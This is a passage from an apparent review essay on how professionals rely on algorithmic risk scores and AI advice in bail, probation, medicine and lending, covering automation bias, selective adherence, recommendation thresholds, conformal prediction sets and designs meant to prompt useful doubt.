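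If professionals treat risk scores in the same way, false alarms will survive human review more often than false reassurances. This is a guess, because a wrong grade is very different from a wrong prediction of violence, and other tasks show a different pattern. Matzen and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, asked people to find objects in images with a tool's help. The participants had more trouble noticing a target the tool had missed than rejecting a false alarm. They could reject a false alarm by checking the marked spot, but they had to search the whole image to find a missed target. Similarly, a social worker whose tool has flagged nothing has to search a family's entire history to find a risk it missed.

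The teachers most likely to accept a harsh AI grade were the younger ones, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 people classify aircraft with AI recommendations. According to Romeo and Conti, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and only those who knew a lot relied on it about the right amount. Teachers who are comfortable with technology may belong to the middle group, which could explain why they were more likely to accept a harsh grade.

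But people can over-rely on a tool even when they don't think highly of it. The students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. In a study of chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it anyway. Küper and colleagues found that trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how far 223 dermatologists relied on a tool. So asking staff whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they will catch its mistakes.

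### Sharing responsibility and avoiding blame

People often make less effort when others share a task, and Aviation Today lists this among the explanations for the cockpit errors. The students who felt most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and they may have felt that way because they had already stopped looking.

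Skitka also tested whether a second person would help, in an experiment where 144 students flew either alone or in pairs who shared the monitoring. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the students flying alone, and followed as many wrong instructions. In England, a senior manager reviews a probation officer's request for recall. If both start from the same score, the second review may add less protection than it appears to. However, the experiment did not test managers, and reviewing a written case for recall is a different job from being a co-pilot.

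Professionals may also follow a tool because they fear blame. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues worried that probation practitioners would do this in high-risk cases to protect themselves. An officer might check a man's "very high" risk rating and believe it is wrong. If she overrides it and he attacks someone, an inquiry will find that she set aside a warning. But if she follows it and he would have been harmless, no one will ever know, because he will have spent the time in prison. She therefore has a reason to follow the tool even if she has weighed the evidence and reached the right conclusion. This kind of overreliance doesn't come from automation bias, so training her to be more sceptical would not fix it.

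None of the experiments described so far reproduces that situation, since the participants had no career or inquiry to think about. The evidence is mixed on the opposite idea, that holding people responsible makes them more careful. Goddard and colleagues listed emphasising accountability among the measures that reduce automation bias, but Romeo and Conti found no empirical support for it in the newer studies. In one of those studies, Kupfer and colleagues reminded 93 people choosing job candidates that they were responsible for the decision, but this did not make them check the AI's recommendations significantly more. A reminder in a laboratory is much weaker than the prospect of a public inquiry. And if an inquiry will punish professionals only for ignoring warnings, accountability may push them towards following the tool.

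### When experts change their minds

Professional training protects people to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

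Those gaps include both the benefit of right suggestions and the damage from wrong ones, because the comparison is not with radiologists reading alone. The system was also unusually likely to mislead readers, because it made no errors at first and then erred on 12 of 40 cases. Still, the very experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped only when the suggested category was too high. Dratsch and colleagues found that less experienced readers accepted those suggestions more often, but all groups missed about as much when the suggested category was too low.

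To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what she thought before seeing it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit.

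The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test. In the 560 assessments made with AI, the experts switched from their first answer to the AI's contrary one 67 times. They corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct answers with wrong ones. Those 38 were about 7% of the 560 assessments, and earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

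On average, the AI improved the experts' estimates, even though more of their switches across the 25% line were wrong than right. Without time pressure, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 with AI.

An expert can be misled by a wrong tool without following it blindly. Suppose she first estimates 20%, which is correct, then sees the AI's figure of 40% and changes her answer to 30%. Researchers use the term "weight of advice" for the distance she moves divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. Here it is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. Meeting halfway is a reasonable policy if an adviser is as accurate as she is and makes independent mistakes, but in this case it moves her over the 25% line and makes her answer wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment,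 reports that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less.

Time pressure did not change the number of overturned answers, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without. But the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. These are small numbers, and a 10-second countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a day with too many specimens. The AI round also always came second, and pathologists are known to vary a good deal on this task, so they might have changed some of the 38 answers on a second look without AI.

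Wrong advice has affected real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Doctors make the same kind of mistake with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. A confident, fluent paragraph may be more persuasive than a category on a mammogram, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly.

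### Selective adherence and algorithm aversion

Several experiments that looked for automation bias found instead that people followed advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each, on decisions about teachers' employment in the Netherlands. Participants overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a similar score and a Dutch-sounding name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice that matches a stereotype and are more willing to question advice that does not.

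Selective adherence would be hard to detect by auditing the tool. Suppose an algorithm gives low scores to 100 teachers from each of two groups, with equal accuracy. If officials act on 40 of the scores in one group and 25 in the other, the algorithm passes a fairness test, but the officials who are supposed to catch its errors have made the decisions discriminatory.

Two smaller studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers scenarios about burglaries, cash-machine robberies and stabbings, and Bashkirova and Krpan tested 114 people on mental health diagnoses. In both studies, participants tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement and distrust those that didn't. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

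Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain people like Gaube's radiologists, who relied on wrong advice from a source they rated poorly. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The pathologists had reached their own conclusions before seeing the AI's estimates, and they too rejected most advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues on judging a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Without a prior conclusion to compare with the output, a professional may base her conclusion on it, and any confirmation bias she has will then make her more inclined to keep agreeing with the tool.

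Algorithm aversion is the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, often after people have seen the machine make a mistake. Nourani and colleagues varied whether people saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors from overreliance but came to underrate it, while those who saw its strengths early trusted it too much. Experts were particularly sensitive to the order. If a judge's first memorable case with a risk tool involves a defendant who was rated "low risk" and then killed someone, the judge may ignore the tool for years, even if it is well calibrated.

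Even without a bad experience, people tend to give advice too little weight. In earlier research on advice of all kinds, they moved their estimates only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, according to Rosbach and colleagues. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI moved theirs about 54% of the way. Neither figure measures whether people moved their estimates in the right cases.

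### Measuring overreliance and under-reliance

We can measure over-reliance as the share of a tool's wrong outputs that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right outputs that they reject. The officer and tool in the first section's example show why we need both measures. The tool was right in 75 of the 100 cases and the officer was right in 70. In the 25 cases where they disagreed, the tool was right 15 times and the officer 10 times. The table shows what could happen once she sees the tool's answers.

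| Officer's behaviour | Matches right outputs (of 75) | Matches wrong outputs (of 25) | Agreement | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the tool | 60 | 15 | 75% | 60% | 20% | 70 |
| Always defers | 75 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75 |
| Switches only when the tool is right | 75 | 15 | 90% | 60% | 0% | 85 |
| Usually switches in the wrong cases | 65 | 25 | 90% | 100% | 13% | 65 |

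In the last two rows the officer agrees with the tool 90% of the time, but she makes 85 correct decisions in one and only 65 in the other. A manager who saw only the agreement rate would miss this difference. The bottom row also shows that one person can rely on a tool both too much and too little, because the officer follows every wrong output and rejects 10 right ones.

If *a* is the tool's accuracy, *o* the officer's overreliance and *u* her under-reliance, her agreement rate is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*. Her accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). The tool's accuracy and her agreement rate are not enough to work out *o* and *u*, because they give only one equation with two unknowns.

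The officer in the top row has never seen the tool, yet she matches 60% of its wrong outputs because the cases that are hard for her are also hard for the tool. Counting those 15 matches as overreliance would attribute to the tool mistakes she made without it. To separate the tool's influence from coincidence, we have to record an officer's answer before she sees the tool's output and look only at the cases where the two disagree. We then count how often she switches in the 15 cases where the tool was right and she was wrong, and how often she keeps her answer in the 10 where she was right and the tool was wrong. The officer in the third row switches in all 15 and keeps her answer in all 10, while the one in the bottom row switches in 5 and keeps her answer in none.

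The pathologists' 7% would be higher if measured this way, because it is the 38 overturned answers as a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and no such error was possible. If, for example, the expert had been right at first and the AI wrong in 150 assessments, the experts would have dropped their correct answer in about a quarter of them.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues applied measures of this kind to 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions in four sets of diagnostic tasks. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but how much the AI improved those decisions varied widely. It had the most influence on readings of X-rays. With MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first answers, which limited the AI's potential benefit.

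These measures are harder to apply to risk decisions than to scans. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but an estimate of 11% is not wrong just because the man goes on to offend. After a detention, we usually can't tell whether the recommendation was wrong, because of the selective labels problem. We also usually don't know the professional's first answer, if she formed one before she saw the score.

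## Does a recommendation affect judgement differently from information?

A risk score leaves a judge to weigh the harm of wrongly detaining a defendant against the harm of wrongly releasing him, while a recommendation already includes its designers' view of how to weigh them. The judge can accept a score and still decide either way, but if she releases a defendant when the tool recommends detention, someone may ask her to explain why.

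### Values inside a threshold

In the earlier bail example, an offence counted as 7 units of harm and a needless detention as 3, so detention was worthwhile above a risk of 30%. We can also work backwards from a threshold to find how whoever set it weighed the two errors. If officials set a tool to recommend detention above a risk of *t*, they treat an offence as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless detention. With a threshold of 50%, they treat the two errors as equally bad. With 30%, they treat an offence as 2.3 times as bad, and with 10%, nine times as bad.

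Officials who set the threshold for "high risk" at a 10% chance of offending accept detaining roughly nine harmless people to prevent one offence among defendants just above it. Many people would hesitate to say in public that they would do this, but the judge may see only the words "high risk", which sound like a fact about the defendant.

A label also doesn't make clear whom the person is being compared with. HMPPS's "very high" band starts at a 6.9% risk, which is very high for people under supervision in the community, but someone who has never seen the figures might take the label to mean that the person will probably do serious harm.

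One label can also cover very different harms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes than for others. If a tool uses a single threshold for the risk of any new arrest, and a court detains everyone above it, the court treats someone likely to shoplift the same as someone likely to stab a person.

Some thresholds may reflect a programme's capacity rather than anyone's view of the harms. Suppose a county has 200 places on a supervision programme and sets the threshold so that about 200 people a year come out as "high risk". A judge who reads the label as a warning about danger is responding to the number of places on the programme.

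A judge who knew all this could ask for the probability and apply her own threshold. But even then, a recommendation might influence her.

### When disagreeing has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this influence mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a professional uses her own information and a tool's recommendation to choose between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. She and the tool's designer agree about how bad each error is, except that she minds an error more if she made it against the tool's advice. The recommendation therefore gives her evidence about the risk and also changes how much risk she is willing to accept.

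In the bail example, the officer released the man labelled "high risk" whose sister had taken him in, because his 23% risk was below her threshold. Now suppose the tool presents the same label as a recommendation to detain him. If she releases him against that recommendation and he offends, she expects 5 units of harm to herself, through blame or regret, on top of the 7 units from the offence. The table shows the harm she expects from each choice.

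| What the tool gives her | Expected harm if she releases him | Expected harm if she detains him |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 23% × 7 = 1.6 | 77% × 3 = 2.3 |
| Label as a recommendation to detain | 23% × 12 = 2.8 | 77% × 3 = 2.3 |

She believes the same thing about the man in both rows, but she detains him only in the second. Her threshold was *C*/(*H* + *C*), or 3/10 (30%). An extra personal penalty *D* for being wrong after going against advice lowers it to *C*/(*H* + *C* + *D*), or 3/15 (20%).

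Of the 1,000 people in that example, 156 had both the label and family support. The officer would have released them all, but the recommendation leads her to detain them all. Of these, 36 would have offended and 120 would not. Total harm rises from 1,052 units to 1,160, the same as if she had followed the label without asking about anyone's family. This is still lower than the 1,380 units without the tool. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none when disagreeing with it carries a very large penalty and the tool has much weaker information than the professional.

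They suggest two sources for the extra cost. One is the fear of blame discussed in the previous section, which discourages release more than detention. Doctors are in a similar position, because an unnecessary test rarely leads to a malpractice suit.

The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. People judge gains and losses against a reference point, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume the recommended action becomes that point. If the officer feels losses twice as strongly as gains, then *D* equals *H*, and her threshold falls to 3/17, or about 18%. A court could reduce the fear of blame by changing how it reviews decisions, but loss aversion would affect her even if nobody reviewed her decision.

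Showing only the score, without a recommendation, may not solve the problem. A doctor who sees a high probability of disease may take it as advice to order a test, and feel that she has gone against the computer if she doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose changing when the tool makes a recommendation. If professionals find it hard to refuse a recommendation to detain, the tool should recommend detention less often than it would if it made the decisions itself. It could also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that professionals can use their own information freely in the cases where that information is most likely to matter.

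Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, ran a similar test with 1,096 online participants, who predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. In one group, after a participant made a prediction, the system showed its own estimate only if it predicted that this would help, which was 37% of the time. This group scored 0.781 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the 0.770 scored by participants who always saw the estimate after making their own. Those who never saw it scored 0.719. Participants only made predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether withholding the estimate made anyone more willing to release a defendant.

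McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is purely theoretical. The closest evidence they cite from real decisions is a 2023 study by Alex Albright, who isolated the effect of recommendations and found that they changed how bail judges weighed risk.

### Does a score make risk matter more?

If a score alone can work as a hidden recommendation, people who see one might give more weight to risk and less to other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. Comparing decisions made with and without the score isn't enough to show this, because a judge who detains more people after seeing scores may be giving more weight to risk, or may have learned that the defendants were more dangerous than she thought.

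In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied only beliefs about risk. They asked 554 online participants to estimate how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate for a defendant, they moved on average 68% of the way from that estimate to the score for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. They also estimated a higher risk than the score in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

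The defendant's race did not explain this second gap once Green and Chen accounted for other facts. Participants tended to raise their estimates for people with prior arrests and convictions, and black defendants had more of these on average. The score already included those records, so participants were counting them twice.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) studied both beliefs about risk and decisions, with 2,140 online participants. Some considered bail, and others considered government home improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes but carry a risk of default. In each task, one group estimated risks and another made decisions. Half of each group saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation. For each defendant or applicant, Green and Chen used the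 first group's average estimate as the risk that the second group perceived. They could then compare decisions about people who seemed equally risky, with and without the score.

In the loan task, the score reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen calculate that if participants had weighed risk as before, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. Instead, rejections rose slightly, to 23.2%. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants without the score had an 8.7% chance of rejecting an applicant, while those with it had an 18.8% chance.

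In the bail task, participants who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in perceived risk. Compared with participants who didn't see it, they were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant whose risk they perceived as 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one whose risk they perceived as 60%. Green and Chen estimate that this change reduced detention for both white and black defendants, but more for white defendants, so the gap in detention rates grew by 1.9 points.

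The participants did not seem to notice. Those who had seen a score expressed *less* support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

The loan result seems to be strong evidence that a score can change people's priorities, but only if the two groups perceived the same risk. Green and Chen had a good reason to keep the groups separate, since asking people to estimate a risk before deciding would itself draw their attention to it. But people who have to give a percentage may simply copy the one on the screen, while people who have to approve or reject a loan may give it less thought. If so, the second group still believed that the applicants were fairly risky, and some of their apparent caution came from neglecting the score.

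Another possible explanation for the bail result is that the score made participants' risk estimates more alike. Fewer of them would then have detained a low-risk defendant or released a high-risk one because of an unusual estimate, and their decisions would have followed the average estimate more closely even if nobody's values had changed. Green and Chen rule out the related idea that the score only made people more confident.

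Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, tested 340 American judges with experience of criminal sentencing. Each judge sentenced a defendant in a fictional case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment. Judges who received the assessment were less likely than those who didn't to imprison the affluent defendant, and more likely to imprison the poor one.

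Poverty can count for or against a defendant in sentencing, which may explain the result. A judge thinking about blame may be more lenient with a man who has had few advantages, but if she is thinking about the future, she may see his lack of money or steady work as a sign that he will offend again. A risk assessment could turn her attention from blame to the future. However, as Green and Chen point out, the experiment can't show whether the judges gave more weight to risk or only changed their estimates of it.

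Green and Chen give some reasons to expect professionals to behave like their participants. Judges show many of the same biases as lay people, and finance professionals have shown even stronger loss aversion. But Green and Chen acknowledge that specialist knowledge and professional identity affect how people respond to risk tools. The judges in Skeem and colleagues' study had specialist knowledge, though they knew that no real person would go to prison.

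### Being told where to look

A tool can also point out that a decision is important without estimating a risk or naming an action. In a 2025 Wharton School paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of alert with a recommendation in an experiment on about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held master titles. They all played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

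Players chose better at critical moments when the AI gave them the move, but on the moves that followed they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. When the AI only alerted them that a moment was critical, the immediate improvement was smaller, but they also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from an alert alone, while novices got less and often needed to see the move.

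Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received the move put in less effort and so understood the position less well. Another possible explanation is that the best move is only the best if the player can find the right moves after it, as Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, another study of chess. A strong engine may lead an amateur into a position she could not have handled, however hard she thought.

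Either problem could arise in probation. Suppose a tool recommends keeping a man in the community with a curfew and weekly drug tests. An officer who accepts the plan has to supervise him for months, and respond when he misses a test or his mother throws him out. If she has not worked out for herself why the plan suits him, she may handle these setbacks badly. The plan may also depend on home visits that she has no time to make.

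But the chess players had advice that was almost always right, and they all had the same goal, which was to win. The risk tools that probation officers use make many errors, and there may be no best decision until someone has weighed the harms. An alert also differs from a risk score, and is more like the search tool that finds an overlooked note about a threat and leaves the officer to decide what it means.

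### The case for a clear recommendation

Professionals can also misuse information that comes without a recommendation. An interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI tool. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but the radiologists gave its output too little weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of real case discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones.

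Even without a recommendation, a prediction can distract professionals from what they know. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. When the radiologists worked without the AI's predictions, the history helped them most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw the predictions, the pattern reversed.

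A simpler output may lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, gave 150 loan officers and other lending professionals simplified versions of real applications to approve or deny. Some saw an AI's probability that the applicant would repay. Others saw only whether the probability was above 50%, which amounts to a recommendation. The second group made the right decision 4 percentage points more often than the first and decided about 7% faster. They were also 6 percentage points more accurate than specialists without AI.

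The simpler output contained less information, but it prevented one kind of mistake. A specialist who sees a 60% chance of repayment and feels uneasy may deny the loan, although approval is the better decision. If she sees only that the applicant is above the threshold, she is more likely to approve it.

This works only with the right threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong also tried 30% and 70%, and specialists did significantly worse with either than with 50%. They knew 50% was about right because they paid participants the same bonus for every correct decision, so both errors cost the same. Nobody can set the threshold for bail or recall that way. The specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked, so following it did little harm to their decisions. A probation officer who has visited a man's home may have such information, and following the AI could then do much more harm.

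Recommendations can also make decisions more consistent. Suppose a more lenient officer counts an offence as 6 units of harm and a needless detention as 4. Her threshold is 40%, so she would release a man with a 37.5% risk, while her colleague with the 30% threshold would detain him. If the tool recommends detention, and she would bear 5 extra units of harm if she released him against its advice and he offended, her threshold falls to 4/15, or 27%. Both officers would then detain him.

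McLaughlin and Spiess accept that pressure to follow a tool's recommendation can improve decisions. If professionals weigh errors differently from the tool's designer, the pressure can bring their decisions closer to what the designer wants. Whether the public should welcome this depends on who chose the tool's threshold and whether anyone can challenge it.

The same pressure can help an agency change its policy by changing its tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that after June 5, 2017, a tool used in US government detention decisions recommended detention much more often than before. Officers disagreed with it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Some officers may have agreed with the harsher recommendations or assumed they were based on new evidence about risk.

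## Can a tool prompt useful doubt?

A recommendation to detain looks the same whether the estimated risk was just above the threshold or far above it. A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software always gives an answer, even when a doctor would be unsure. The second part of the argument for augmentation is that a tool could instead show a professional that a case is less certain than it seems.

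Doubt is useful only if it falls mostly on the cases the professional has got wrong. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* suggests that a tool can find many of those cases. Medical experts diagnosed 200 cases with help from ConfiDx, a language model that gives a diagnosis and explains what is uncertain about it. The experts' first diagnoses were wrong in 38 cases. ConfiDx's diagnosis differed from theirs in 42 cases, and the experts were wrong in 28 of those. Rechecking the disagreements would therefore have found errors in two of every three cases, compared with about one in 16 among the 158 cases where the experts and the model agreed.

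The experts were better than ConfiDx at every part of the task, but its help still made them 10.7% better at recognising that a case was uncertain and 26.3% better at explaining why. So a tool can show experts where to look again even when it performs worse than they do. Its help did not substantially improve their diagnoses, perhaps because they ignored the disagreements, or looked again and still could not tell which diagnosis was right.

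### Stating the uncertainty

The simplest way for a tool to prompt doubt is to show a probability. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw an AI's ranked list of suggested labels, and about half also saw the probability of each label. People who saw the probabilities chose the right label 57% of the time, and the others 52%. Those who saw them were not significantly more confident, so they were less overconfident. However, anyone who always took the AI's top suggestion would have been right 59% of the time.

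A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a tool estimates that two men each have a 30% risk of offending. The first estimate comes from 1,000 people with similar records, 300 of whom offended, and the second comes from only 20 people, six of whom offended. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well, is about 27% to 33% for the first man and about 15% to 52% for the second. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) argues that a tool should report this greater uncertainty when a defendant's record is unusual and the training data contain few people like him.

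A prediction set lists every plausible answer. A method called conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For example, a probation tool might give each man a probability for three outcomes over the next year: no offence, a non-violent offence or a violent one. Its developers take 99 past cases not used to train it. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the tool gave the actual outcome, so surprising outcomes score higher. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If that score is 0.80, a new man's set contains every outcome with a probability above 20%, because those outcomes would score below 0.80.

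| | No offence | Non-violent offence | Violent offence | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 85% | 10% | 5% | No offence |
| Ben | 52% | 31% | 17% | No offence, non-violent offence |
| Carl | 41% | 33% | 26% | All three |

The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score among those of the 99 old cases. If the new case is the same sort of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the tool's probabilities are poor, although a poor tool will tend to give larger sets. It doesn't hold if offending or policing has changed since the old cases. The developers also know outcomes only for people who were free to offend, so the guarantee may not extend to the kind of person courts usually jail.

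*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of such sets with 450 online participants. Participants named objects in photographs, identified the emotion in online comments or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three.

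In an unplanned analysis, Cresswell and colleagues found that the sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing people when they did not need to doubt. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was still more accurate than the people who had its help. In the emotion task, that answer was right 67% of the time.

Other tests have been less favourable. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) found that people labelling easy images did no better with prediction sets than with the model's top answer or answers, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the right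 class of cell abnormality, but often included unlikely ones too.

A more basic problem is that prediction sets can leave out unlikely but serious outcomes. Ben's set leaves out a violent offence, although he has a 17% chance of committing one. An officer might think that chance more than enough to act on, because violence does much more harm than the other outcomes. Where offending is rare, a tool could meet its guarantee by listing only "no offence" for everyone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between such guarantees and decision-makers' goals as "murky". An officer who has to weigh unequal harms would do better with a calibrated probability for each outcome.

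### Evidence for and against

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that tools should stop giving answers and instead supply evidence for and against each option the professional chooses to consider. He calls this evaluative AI. In a recall case, the tool might show the missed appointments and the former partner's report as evidence for recall, and show as evidence against it that the man has kept his job and that the appointments clashed with a new night shift. Because the tool makes no recommendation, the officer can't defer to one or later be accused of ignoring one.

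A "reflection machine" prompts a professional with questions about her own decision, such as which fact would change her mind. A machine devil's advocate generates arguments against whatever she, her colleagues or another tool has proposed.

All three designs could help an officer who has overlooked something, but each has a weakness. Two columns of equal length can make a clear case look balanced. An officer who already wants to recall the man can read only the column that supports her, just as the police officers in the burglary scenarios accepted advice that matched their own view. A devil's advocate that objects to every decision gives her no information about which decisions are wrong. In the earlier Bayesian terms, its objections have a likelihood ratio of 1. ConfiDx disagreed with 74% of the experts' wrong diagnoses and 9% of their right ones, a ratio between 8 and 9.

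### Deciding first

Another approach changes when the professional sees the output, not the output itself. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" procedures. Participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion to appear, or ask to see it. These procedures reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for agencies that want staff to use them willingly.

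An officer who has written down her own estimate may refuse to change it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports how often dermatologists changed their answers after seeing an AI's advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, so they doubted their own answers too little.

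People seem to take advice more seriously when it is rare, even if it is badly timed. In Noti and Chen's bail experiment, all the participants who received advice estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the algorithm's estimate. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate moved 32% of the way towards it on average, while those who saw it only when the system predicted that it would help moved 81% of the way. A third group saw it at random times and moved 77% of the way, but their final predictions were less accurate than those of people who always saw it.

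To decide when to show people the algorithm's advice, Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 predictions that people had made in an earlier experiment. This model predicted when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the outcome than the person's, and its choice of whether to give advice was right 74% of the time. An agency would need the same kind of data on its own staff. It could only check whether the algorithm or the staff member was closer in cases where the defendant went free, which is known as the selective labels problem.

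Selective advice also changed which errors people made. If a person's estimate above 30% counts as a prediction that the defendant will break his release terms, people who always saw the algorithm's estimate raised false alarms for 38% of the defendants who complied. With selective advice, this fell to 23%, but the share of actual violators whom people missed rose from 42% to 51%. Among 1,000 defendants like those in the experiment, that means about 100 fewer false alarms and 30 more missed violations. Selective advice is therefore better unless a missed violation is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who weighed them 7 to 3, as in the earlier bail example, would choose it.

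When people make their own estimate before seeing the tool's, that first estimate may also become less independent with practice. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero. Participants without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their usual ones. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate every time almost stopped giving zeros, even in the estimates they made before seeing it. Those who received selective advice continued to give them.

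### Flagging uncertain cases

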